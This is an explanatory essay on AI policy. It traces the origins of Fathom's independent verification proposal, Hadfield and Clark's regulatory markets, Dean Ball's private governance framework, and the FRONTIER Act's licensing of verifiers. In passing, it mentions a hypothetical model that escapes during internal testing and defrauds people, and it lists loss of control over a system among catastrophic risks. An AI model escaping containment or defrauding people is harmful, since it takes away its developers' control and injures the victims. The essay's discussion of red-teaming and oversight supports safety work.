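# Andrew Freedman's AI verification proposal and its sources in regulatory markets, private governance and self-regulation

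## Freedman's proposal and how it came about

Andrew Freedman is an American lawyer and policy adviser who wants governments to license private expert bodies to check whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are safe. In his original version, the checks were voluntary, and an AI company that passed would gain some protection in later injury lawsuits. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the idea in US state legislatures since 2025. Fathom first called the licensed bodies multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) and now calls them independent verification organizations (IVOs). California has since enacted SB 813, which Fathom sponsored (Fathom, 2026), and in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to implement it faster.

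Freedman's proposal builds on two earlier ones. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets the goals and companies must buy regulation from competing licensed firms. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed "private governance", in which developers may seek certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

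Freedman came to AI from state politics and cannabis regulation. He holds a law degree from Harvard, served as chief of staff to Colorado's lieutenant governor and later became a partner at the public affairs firm Forbes Tate Partners, according to *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025), an event page from the Washington think tank CSIS. He was also Colorado's "cannabis czar" while the state built its rules for legal marijuana. In *Private Governance*, a July 2025 interview with him and Hadfield on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the Colorado system worked best where officials could revise it. For instance, they had not foreseen the problems with edibles and changed the rules once they saw them.

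Fathom started around mid-2024. Freedman was its chief strategy officer when he launched the proposal, and the credits of *Live from Ashby*, a podcast episode by Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026), still listed him under nearly the same title in February 2026. He is now chief executive, and his co-founder Bri Treece is president, according to Fathom's staff list. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including the leading AI labs. In October, Fathom (2026) announced its newest body, an Executive Council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts.

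### Rules, outcomes and self-regulation

Traditional regulation, which lawyers call command and control, prescribes what a company must do. In the interview, Hadfield gave the example of air pollution. A regulator in the 1970s would name the particular scrubber that a factory had to fit to its smokestack. An outcome standard limits only how much pollution may leave the smokestack, and the factory chooses its own equipment. For AI, she suggested an acceptable accident rate for self-driving cars, or a limit on how much a model may help someone trying to build a bioweapon.

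Freedman objects to command and control partly because, he argued, nobody can predict AI well enough to write guardrails that will still make sense six months later. He also thinks detailed rules encourage bad habits inside companies, which treat the rule as a minimum and hand it to the compliance department while the business unit carries on as before. A third problem is that the people who understand the technology best are mostly the ones building and selling it, as Hadfield and Freedman wrote in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* (May 2026), and much of what they know is proprietary.

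The obvious alternative is self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules. Freedman objects that this creates a conflict of interest. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) says that nobody should expect or trust industry "to grade its own homework". Hadfield and Freedman add that a company that breaks its own rules risks little beyond its reputation, and that self-regulation can weaken support for binding law by giving the appearance of accountability. Like Hadfield and Clark (2026) in *Regulatory Markets*, they say that governments have a technical deficit and that leaving the rules to industry creates a democratic deficit, because companies then make choices about values that belong to the public.

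### What a court asks

Freedman's proposal relies on tort law to influence companies. Tort law is largely made by judges, and it lets a person who has suffered harm sue whoever caused it. The usual claim against a careless company is negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable steps, and caused the injury through that failure. Judges and juries decide which steps were reasonable only after the harm has occurred, and in the summer of 2025 they had hardly begun to do so for AI. The closest thing to a signal from the courts that Freedman could cite was a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI that had just survived a motion to dismiss.

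A defendant who proves an affirmative defence defeats the claim even if the plaintiff has proved all of this. For example, a defendant who admits punching the plaintiff can still win by proving self-defence. A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The court assumes that the company took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise.

### The design of spring 2025

In spring 2025 Fathom published a three-page statement, with Freedman's name at the foot, that laid out the scheme in five steps.

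1. A state legislature authorizes its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to license MROs. An applicant must be sufficiently independent of the industry and have both technical and legal credibility.

2. AI companies that want certification opt in. The MRO identifies and monitors their risks, collects the information it needs from them, and certifies that they follow best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage.

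3. Certification gives the company an affirmative defence in tort against claims for those two kinds of harm. The defence fails if the company acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than the ordinary sort.

4. The MRO can revoke the certificate of a company that stops complying, which ends the protection.

5. The attorney general can revoke the licence of an MRO that behaves negligently.

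Suppose that a certified chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about her medication and she falls ill. At trial she proves that a reasonably careful company would have caught the fault. That would normally be enough to win, but under step 3 she loses because the company has a certificate, unless she can also prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The public would give up ordinary negligence claims against certified companies in exchange for an inspection in advance. Freedman defended this exchange in the interview by saying that the goal should be fewer injured people, and that he would rather see fewer lawsuits because fewer bad things had happened. That works only if certification prevents injuries, and nobody could tell in 2025 whether it does because no MROs existed yet.

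None of the five steps has the state decide how safe an AI system must be. The MRO both determines best practice and checks whether companies follow it. In his statement, Freedman mentioned the public's policy goals only in a general remark that MROs would still answer to them, and he did not say who would pay an MRO.

By July he was filling some of these gaps. He said government should examine the private bodies' finances to make sure that the labs had not provided the seed money and that a certifier could afford to turn applicants down. A certifier that has to pass four labs out of five to stay in business will pass them even if they don't meet its standards.

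He also agreed with his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, that SB 813, as then drafted, placed great trust in the attorney general, and he wanted something closer to an expert commission. This is awkward for his argument, which assumes that governments know too little to write rules for AI but relies on a government office to judge whether the private rule-writers are any good. Hadfield accepted in the same conversation that the system is only as good as that oversight. She thinks government should move its staff and expertise from supervising labs in detail, which she considers almost impossible for it, to supervising the private rule-writers. That may well be easier, but it still requires people in government who can tell a good safety test from a bad one.

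### Polls, workshops and the choice of tort law

Freedman gave his fullest account of the proposal's origins that same spring, in *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*. He opens with the precedents of the railway companies that created North America's time zones and the engineers' body that develops internet standards. He says that Fathom then began to circulate a private governance approach to AI and ask for reactions. His main evidence is a poll in which 65% of voters said they would trust a public-private coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50% for the companies themselves and 45% for the federal government.

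Those figures come from an online survey of 1,515 registered voters that FTP Insights ran from July 1 to 5, 2024, in partnership with one Democratic and one Republican pollster. Fathom (2024) also reported that only 39% trusted elected officials in Washington. More broadly, Fathom concluded in its inaugural report that the public doubted government's ability to create guardrails and felt ambivalent about the AI companies. Freedman also cites a second survey, which Fathom (2024) conducted among 2,558 registered voters that September.

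The 65% is weaker support for MROs than it seems, because the coalition in the question included AI companies, while an MRO must be independent of the industry to get a licence. Trusting such a coalition to help with guardrails also doesn't mean agreeing that a certified company should be harder to sue. And the companies ranked above the federal government, which fits poorly with a scheme whose final safeguard is a public official. The survey in Fathom's *AI Governance* (2026) is more relevant. It found that 71% trusted independent experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials.

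Freedman writes that after the polls, Fathom discussed the idea with hundreds of people over several months and found support for it, for varying reasons. Fathom then invited 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society to the first Ashby Workshops in Middleburg, Virginia, in January 2025, according to its *The Ashby Workshops 2025 Report Highlights*. Participants worried that the governance debate focused too much on what current models could do, and that any rules written soon would address today's risks and quickly go out of date. They also wanted room to make mistakes and correct them. Freedman says these reflections led Fathom towards regulatory markets, where a private regulator can change its methods without waiting for a legislature.

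In the July interview, Freedman told the story in a slightly different order. He said the polling and conversations came first and showed that almost everyone rejected both heavy top-down rules and leaving matters to the labs. Fathom then looked for a third way, he said, and found that Hadfield had been thinking about one for years. According to the paper, Fathom already had the idea of private governance when it sought feedback. The July 2024 survey fits the paper's account somewhat better, since it already asked voters about a public-private coalition.

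Because of the uncertainty about AI, Fathom also decided not to invent a new liability regime. Several advisers, whom Freedman does not name, recommended starting with tort law for two reasons. First, every state has tort law, and when one state defines the care that companies owe to consumers, it influences the standard in other states. A single state could therefore open a way to a national standard at a time when Freedman considered federal legislation unrealistic. Second, tort law already deals with physical injury and property damage, which are among the nearer-term worries about AI. Freedman concedes that the fit is rough and that AI can do other kinds of harm.

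In the interview he added a third attraction, which is that tort makes everyone be realistic about where harm will come from, because companies will pay for certification only where they expect to be liable. But if the labs are confident that nobody will ever sue them over some danger, a certificate covering it has no value to them, however grave the danger is. Lawsuits are also of little use for the very largest disasters, and Freedman said he would like to see SB 813 amended to exclude such disasters. By June 2026 Fathom had gone further, holding that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks or loss of control over a system, and voluntary for harm to persons and property.

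### Stated and inferred debts

Freedman told Labenz that "so much of the heart of this idea comes from professor Hadfield." He specifically credited her with the "race to the top", in which certifiers compete to show government that the companies they certify do less harm. His spring paper describes regulatory markets and says Fathom moved in that direction, but names neither Hadfield nor Clark. Fathom's later *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop in Paris in February 2026, calls Hadfield "a key architect" of regulatory markets for AI.

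Ball's contribution is harder to establish. Freedman named him in the interview as another thinker who had seen a third way, Labenz called him a research partner of Fathom, and Fathom lists both him and Hadfield as affiliate members. He is certainly connected with Fathom, but Freedman did not say which features of the proposal came from him. Freedman's proposal most resembles Ball's in its central bargain, voluntary certification in return for protection in court. Hadfield explained that her original version with Clark required companies to buy regulation, so they needed no incentive. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critique of these proposals in general, treats Fathom's work as an adaptation of Ball's version. Freedman's own paper attributes the choice of tort law to those unnamed advisers. Ball may have been one of them, and since he worked with Fathom,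 he may also have taken ideas from it.

Freedman's favorite historical comparison for his scheme is Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark appears on electrical goods. He says the organization began by inspecting exhibits for fire risk at a world's fair in the late nineteenth century, and that lawmakers started writing its mark into law about a hundred years later. He thinks AI cannot wait that long, and he doubts that private verifiers would keep the public good in mind without some accountability to government.

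Freedman may have drawn on the self-regulatory organizations of American finance, but this is an inference. The name "multistakeholder regulatory organization" resembles theirs, with "multistakeholder" in place of "self". The structure is also similar, because FINRA, the private body that regulates brokerage firms, answers to a federal agency much as an MRO would answer to an attorney general. Freedman's spring paper lists finance among the industries whose history Fathom had reviewed, but it recounts only the histories of railways and the internet. Hadfield brought up FINRA in July. Freedman made the comparison in the May 2026 article he wrote with her, but that is so late that it is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

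### From MRO to IVO

The name MRO fell out of use soon after the spring. Labenz still used it in July for the bodies in SB 813, while Hadfield, in the same conversation, spoke of independent verification organizations. The new term also appears in the description of *A New AI Regulatory Regime?*, a podcast episode on the bill by Frazier, Wagner and Freedman (2025), dated 29 July.

The role changed along with the name, and "verification" describes the new role better than "regulatory" does. An MRO was to develop best practices and then certify companies against them. In the IVO model as Fathom described it in June 2026, the government sets the safety outcomes and the licensed body tests whether a system meets them, so the builder, tester and standard-setter are separate parties.

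The legal reward also shrank. In July 2025 Freedman said that "liability shield" was probably too strong a term for what SB 813 offered, which by then was a rebuttable presumption. The user with the bad medication advice would now win if she proved that the company had been careless, even if it was certified. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption weakens her position far less than the affirmative defence would have, and gives a company far less reason to apply for certification. Freedman said he was open to adjusting the level of protection, and that he initially wanted enough to attract the first participants.

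## Regulatory markets: government sets the goal and licensed firms regulate

Hadfield and Clark's design requires companies to participate, so it does not depend on legal protection to attract them. Freedman dropped that requirement in 2025, but two members of Congress proposed it again in 2026 for large AI developers.

### From a 2017 book to a 2026 article

Hadfield first set out the model in her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017), as an answer to regulatory problems across the global economy. Clark and Hadfield applied it to AI in a 2019 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Both had ties to OpenAI at the time, and the preprint appeared a few months after the company released GPT-2, an early language model. Their worked example was a commercial drone whose AI an attacker might fool with doctored inputs. A second preprint followed in 2023, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published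 the full article in its winter 2026 issue. By then the main example was a general-purpose AI model that might help someone build a bioweapon.

In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom claimed to have developed the IVO with Fathom colleagues "a decade ago". That can't be literally true, because Fathom started around mid-2024, but the date roughly matches that of Hadfield's book.

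### The two deficits

The technical deficit is the difficulty of turning a goal like fairness into something an engineer can test. Hadfield and Clark give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for organizations that build or use AI. A company that follows it must adopt objectives such as fairness, assess how its AI affects people and keep records. But the company decides what fairness means and how to measure it. Hadfield and Clark find the same gap in the European Union's AI Act and in the voluntary framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Both call for developers to assess and reduce risks, but neither sets an acceptable level of risk.

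Hadfield and Clark describe a partial counterexample from China, where a technical standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. So a government can write precise requirements for AI quickly. But Hadfield and Clark point out that nobody knows how this standard affects the quality and cost of the systems. Choosing numbers that make people safer may be harder than writing precise rules.

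The democratic deficit concerns who decides what standards require. Private standards bodies began with matters such as screw threads and steel rails, where the public had little at stake beyond a working market. Even when lives were at stake, people often agreed on the goal, so there was little need for a vote. In 1836, for example, the private Franklin Institute drew up safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. AI standards also cover contested questions, such as what counts as discrimination, that societies normally leave to legislators, judges and juries. The public also has to pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen of them, under a licence that forbade sharing.

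### How the market would work

The government's goal may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, work out how to achieve the goal and sell their services to "targets," Hadfield and Clark's term for businesses that build or use AI. A private regulator can write ordinary rules and inspect for compliance, but Hadfield and Clark hope it will also invent new technology, such as software that searches a car company's driving data for dangerous behavior. The regulator's contract with a target and its authorization from the government together let it impose requirements and collect fines.

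The government then checks the regulator's results. For instance, it might sample transactions from all the banks that use a particular regulator and see how many involve money laundering. If the results are poor, it can suspend the regulator's licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

In 2019 Clark and Hadfield described a collective action problem that helps to explain why companies would be required to hire a regulator. AI companies are racing each other, safety work is slow and expensive, and a company that does more of it than its rivals may fall behind. Hadfield and Clark also want money and engineers to go into overseeing AI, as they now go into building it. They cite the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments imposed many new reporting duties on banks and private vendors built the software the banks needed to comply. A duty to hire a regulator would presumably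 create paying customers for AI oversight in the same way.

Targets choose their regulator and can switch. Regulators compete for them on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they achieve the public goal, because each regulator must meet the government's standard to keep its licence. A self-driving car company may pick the regulator that is cheapest or interferes least with its engineering, and the accident rate should still stay within the limit.

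This works only if the government can measure the result. Car accidents are common enough to count, but if a harm is rare or takes years to appear, a regulator can cut its prices by checking less and look more efficient. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the "race to the top" that Freedman credits to Hadfield, because a regulator wins no extra business by exceeding the government's standard.

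### Testing models for bioweapons risk

Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is a plan to reduce the risk of one such rare harm, the use of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) to make a biological weapon. The private regulators would be red-teaming companies, which attack models to find ways around their safeguards. The government would first announce when it will start licensing these companies and set a date by which every frontier developer, including those that release their models openly, must have a paid contract with one.

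The government then appoints a group of experts to decide who gets a licence. At first they apply only a general principle, that an applicant's testing must justify "high confidence" that even state-of-the-art attacks on the model will not help non-state groups to produce certain dangerous toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and as state of the art. They give applicants early guidance, judge the first batch, and then re-examine the licensed companies fairly often, adding detailed requirements or numerical measures as they learn. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of business to attract nonprofit testers, among which they include METR and Apollo Research. These nonprofits might raise more philanthropic money or become companies and look for investors.

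Nobody can count bioweapon attacks the way they count car accidents, so the experts have to judge the quality of the tests. That is a judgment about methods, which the design was meant to leave to others while government set the goals. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still need more technical staff. Their design probably reduces the technical deficit, because evaluating a few testing methods is easier than inventing them, but it doesn't eliminate it.

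### What Freedman kept and changed

Freedman's 2025 proposal kept the licensing, the competition between private bodies and their freedom to choose methods. It made buying regulation optional instead of compulsory, and offered legal protection as an incentive. Clark and Hadfield's 2019 preprint also suggests that industry could try the model voluntarily, but as a precursor to government oversight. Freedman's five steps did not lead to a compulsory stage.

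Freedman made a deeper change to who sets the standard. Hadfield and Clark address the democratic deficit by having government decide what is safe enough, whereas Freedman left that decision to the MRO. His arrangement is close to the one they criticize in standards bodies, except that an MRO could lose its licence. Fathom's later IVO model moved back towards Hadfield and Clark's position.

### Five developers and three verifiers

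Competition between verifiers also depends on how many clients there are. Suppose five frontier developers pay equal fees and are spread as evenly as possible over three verifiers, which have no other income. Two verifiers then have two clients each and the third has one. Losing a client would cost either of the first two half its revenue and the third all of it. Hadfield and Clark mention a much larger field, with 1,000 companies and five or ten regulators. Under the same assumptions, each regulator would have 100 to 200 clients, and losing one would cost it between 0.5% and 1% of its revenue.

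The government has to watch a verifier more closely when being strict would lose it a larger share of its business. Suppose a verifier cares only about money and has two clients, one of which will leave if the verifier fails its model. If the verifier is lenient, it keeps both clients instead of one, but it loses both if the government finds out and revokes its licence. Strictness is therefore more profitable only if the government's chance of finding out is above 50%. If the verifier had 100 clients and strictness would still lose it only one, the chance would only have to be above 1%. Real verifiers would also care about their reputation and might have other income, so this calculation exaggerates the temptation to be lenient, but the difference between the two cases is very large.

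Making verification compulsory helps somewhat, because a developer that must have a verifier gains nothing by leaving a strict one unless it can find a more lenient one. Under Freedman's voluntary scheme, a developer could also leave altogether, though it would lose its legal protection. Making the scheme optional therefore gave developers more power over their verifiers.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, competition between regulators will be difficult to sustain. They suggest that governments could enforce antitrust law, limit each regulator's market share and make it easier for companies to switch regulators. Regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheat, and could find more clients by getting licences in many countries. Governments would have far fewer bodies to supervise than if they regulated every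 company directly.

Several of these replies are weak for frontier AI. Easy switching keeps verifiers from becoming complacent, but it also makes a developer's threat to leave more credible. A limit of two clients per verifier would prevent a monopoly, but every verifier would depend on at least one client for half or more of its fees. The leading developers already operate worldwide, so licences in more countries would add few new clients. And a government saves little work by supervising three verifiers instead of five developers. The reply about rivals is stronger, though a verifier would have to learn something about its competitors' confidential work before it could expose them.

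### Fathom's two tiers

In June 2026 Fathom proposed a compulsory tier for catastrophic risks, which also covers weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that improve themselves. Fathom expected companies to join the voluntary tier, which covers injuries and property damage, for market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. It conceded that a competitive market "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one", and left open whether there should be only one IVO.

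Fathom didn't explain the concession, but a good reason for it is that there would be few clients to compete for. Many businesses could injure someone with an AI product, but few can build a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Hadfield and Clark's design combines compulsion with competition, and Fathom's position implies that this is hard to do for the most dangerous systems.

### The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

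The federal proposals put mandatory requirements first. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that the draft followed months of negotiation and that the cyber capabilities of the AI model Mythos motivated Trahan. The draft is 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

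The draft would require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an IVO, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the IVOs. The office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes such private bodies as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The sponsors' reason for using them resembles Hadfield and Clark's argument about the technical deficit.

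On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires a frontier developer to hire an IVO only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

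An organization that wants a licence submits a plan describing its tests, its methods and how it will keep them up to date. An Under Secretary of Commerce decides whether the plan is adequate and can take advice from expert panels, much as in the bioweapons example. Once hired, the IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the response. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

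The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified fail to meet the Act's standard, unless the IVO had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. This is the part of the bill closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, because the licence depends on results and the methods can change. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

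The bill's standard is vaguer than Hadfield and Clark's design requires. It calls for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophe is an incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Someone still has to decide, for example, how much medical progress would justify a given chance of catastrophe. The Under Secretary approves each IVO's method, and the IVO then applies it to a particular developer. A private body would therefore make much of the value judgment that Hadfield and Clark wanted to reserve for government.

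*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, an essay on the draft, criticizes the same definition. It compares the scheme to Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law on corporate accounting under which managers define a company's financial controls and auditors assess them. It warns that such assessments gradually become box-ticking without a firm minimum standard.

The IVO also starts from rules the developer has written. It assesses whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are adequate. Hadfield and Clark call this management-based regulation, and they meant their own model to go further. Fathom said in June that the federal draft called for an independent crash test of the models themselves. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require such a test, but it leaves room for one, since IVOs get access to a developer's systems and must propose benchmarks when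 they apply for a licence.

An IVO also lacks the powers of Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, which can impose requirements and collect fines. An IVO can only recommend corrective action, and the bill leaves later regulations to determine when that action becomes mandatory. In its statement on the bill, Fathom asked for more government powers to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

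In the same statement, Freedman praised "a competitive market of independent verifiers". His praise is surprising after Fathom's concession in June, because the bill covers only the compulsory tier and few companies meet its thresholds. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defends the spending requirement as sparing smaller innovators unnecessary red tape, but the requirement also leaves IVOs with few clients. The sponsors evidently foresaw some difficulty, because the bill requires a yearly report to Congress on the number of IVOs, their independence and the barriers to entering the market.

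However, the bill sets no minimum number of IVOs. Existing developers would have a year to hire one once the first IVO with room for a client is licensed, so a single IVO could end up assessing all of them. The government's main hold over that IVO would be its licence, but revoking it for poor work would interrupt the assessments. The bill makes IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark mention a similar protection when they discuss the failure of credit rating agencies before 2008.

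Coverage could shrink further. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the assessments will not cover those models.

Hadfield and Clark warn that regulatory markets fail when governments do not pay for proper oversight of the private regulators. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries. The FRONTIER Act contains neither provision, although Congress could still supply the money through another bill.

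The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. The kind of state scheme Freedman originally proposed would probably survive, since it is voluntary and deals with ordinary injuries and property damage.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In September 2026 it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That month Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

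## Private governance: certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed that developers who pass a private body's audits should get protection from lawsuits over what other people do with their models. The framework is voluntary, and this protection gives developers a reason to join. California's SB 813 began with a similar bargain in 2025, but the law Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 contains almost none of it.

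### How Ball's framework works

A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the AI industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A frontier developer may apply to any of them for certification, and that body then audits the developer once a year.

In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort claims over misuse by others. If a criminal uses its model to defraud someone, the victim can sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws the certificate. It also remains liable for its own operations, so if a model escapes during internal tests and starts defrauding people, the victims can sue the developer.

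The commission re-examines the private bodies periodically and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, but it has no broad power to make rules. The private bodies therefore decide how safe a developer has to be, as in Freedman's 2025 proposal. Ball suggests that lawmakers could set targets for them, such as a number of incidents, once there is enough data on the harm AI does.

### The case against relying on lawsuits

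Ball argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. An electricity company has to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody can sue it over a customer's misuse of electricity. Courts normally limit a company's liability to harms it could reasonably have foreseen. Ball thinks this limit would fail for AI, because people use intelligence in everything they do, so a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable.

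The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer has more control over misuse than a telephone company does. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can often monitor how customers use it. Ball himself lists such safeguards among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also points out that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. The rules that accompany their protection from lawsuits are compulsory, whereas those in his proposal would be voluntary.

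Ball's second argument is that if legislatures do nothing, judges and juries with no particular expertise will set the first standards, in whatever order cases arrive. He fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its competition with China. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whichever company has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

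Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program exists to pay victims, whereas Ball's framework has no compensation fund. Someone injured through the misuse of a certified model could seek damages only from the person who misused it, who may be unable to pay or impossible to find.

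He makes a subtler argument in *Putting private governance into action*, a shorter version of the proposal published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Suppose a developer discovers an unlikely but serious danger that nobody outside the company has noticed. Fixing it would be expensive, and disclosing it would make it harder to argue in court that any harm it caused was unforeseeable. The threat of a lawsuit then gives the developer a reason to keep quiet.

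Ball also presents the voluntary scheme as a competitor to existing law. He reasons that developers who expect the courts to treat them well can stay out, so the number who join would show which system works better. But that number would only show which system developers prefer. People injured by AI misuse would have no choice between the two, and they would suffer if the private standards were too low.

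### Two companies and a lenient regulator

Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient certifier. His remedy is that when a certifier loses its licence, the developers it certified lose their protection from lawsuits. For example, companies A and B might both choose Private Regulator C, which everyone knows to be lax. If B's models then cause a major harm, the commission revokes C's licence, and A loses its protection too, even though its own models played no part in the harm. This risk should lead both companies to avoid C.

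How well this works depends on how long A stays unprotected. In the newsletter version, Ball says the innocent company could find another certifier. He mentions retroactive liability only as an option, so A would presumably lose its protection only from when C lost its licence. Suppose that misuse claims would cost A $100 million a year without protection, and that choosing C over a stricter body saves it $30 million a year. If A needs six months to find a new certifier, losing C costs it $50 million, so choosing C is still profitable unless the chance of C losing its licence in a given year is above 60%. Damage to A's reputation would lower that threshold, but A would still have to expect quite aggressive enforcement before it chose a stricter body.

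Ball doesn't expect aggressive enforcement. He told a reader on Hyperdimensional that revoking a licence would be very expensive for a state and that the harm would have to be quite bad to warrant it. Revocation would be even harder if most of the leading developers had chosen C, because the commission would be removing protection from much of the industry at once. Developers might therefore feel safer with C when their competitors have chosen it too, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

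### Ball's version and Fathom's

Ball and Fathom influenced each other. Soon after the first Ashby Workshops, Ball announced in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* that he was becoming a Fathom fellow to research private governance. In his paper, he thanks Freedman and Bri Treece and names Hadfield and Clark's work on regulatory markets among its largest inspirations. The paper's seven points share phrases with Freedman's five steps, including the exception for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. One of them probably borrowed from the other, or both used a common draft. Ball says he had no part in writing or reviewing any bill.

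The two versions still differ in several ways.

| | Ball's paper | Freedman's spring 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | A commission, ideally federal | A state attorney general |
| Who can join | Developers of frontier AI software | AI companies in general |
| Which harms count | Tort harms from other people's misuse of a model | Personal injury and property damage |
| Protection | Safe harbour | Affirmative defence |

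Ball's newsletter version is the broadest. It lets either an attorney general or a commission issue the licences and protects developers from all tort liability in the state.

A hypothetical lawsuit shows how much the type of protection matters. Suppose a vandal uses a certified AI model to break into the control system of a bakery's freezers, and the stock spoils. The baker sues the developer and proves that a reasonably careful company would have blocked the vandal's requests. She would normally win if the developer had no special protection.

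- **Rebuttable presumption.** She still wins, because she has proved carelessness.
- **Affirmative defence.** She loses once the developer proves that it had a valid certificate, unless she can show recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.
- **Safe harbour.** She loses, with the same exceptions. The developer has no liability to defend against, so the case may end earlier and at less expense.

Ball's paper allows for a presumption as a softer alternative, but he thinks that some developers might then decline to join.

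Freedman says Fathom did not invent a new liability regime. This is accurate about the courts and the kinds of harm, which his plan left unchanged. But ending ordinary negligence claims against certified companies would be a major change to liability law, and it would benefit only those defendants. His description fits the later presumption much better.

### Objections to the bargain

In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage found much to like in the plan and opened a shared document for debating it, but the debate reached no conclusion. In a comment that a reader copied from the document to Hyperdimensional, one participant objected that liability is among the best protections against dangers that technical standards miss. A certifier can test only for problems that somebody has thought of, but a company liable for any careless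 harm has a reason to look for others.

Ball answered a similar objection by suggesting that the protection could weaken for larger harms. His paper gives the example of a full safe harbour below $500 million in property damage and a presumption, or nothing, above it. He doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because a catastrophe would bankrupt most AI developers anyway and, he says, companies tend to ignore risks of that size. This is a good argument about catastrophes, but it doesn't cover a harm of $10 million, which a large developer could afford and would rather avoid. The $500 million threshold would also restore liability for the largest harms, where Ball thinks it works worst.

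Another dispute is whether anyone can certify AI safety yet. Ball said that insurance wouldn't work because insurers have too little data to estimate the risks. A reader answered that certifiers would have the same problem. Ball accepted that methods for assessing AI were immature, but he expected them to improve in the year or so it would take to set up the system. Certifiers do have an advantage over insurers, since they can require specific safeguards without putting a price on the risk. But they would still be granting legal protection without knowing how much harm the safeguards prevent. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that poorly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

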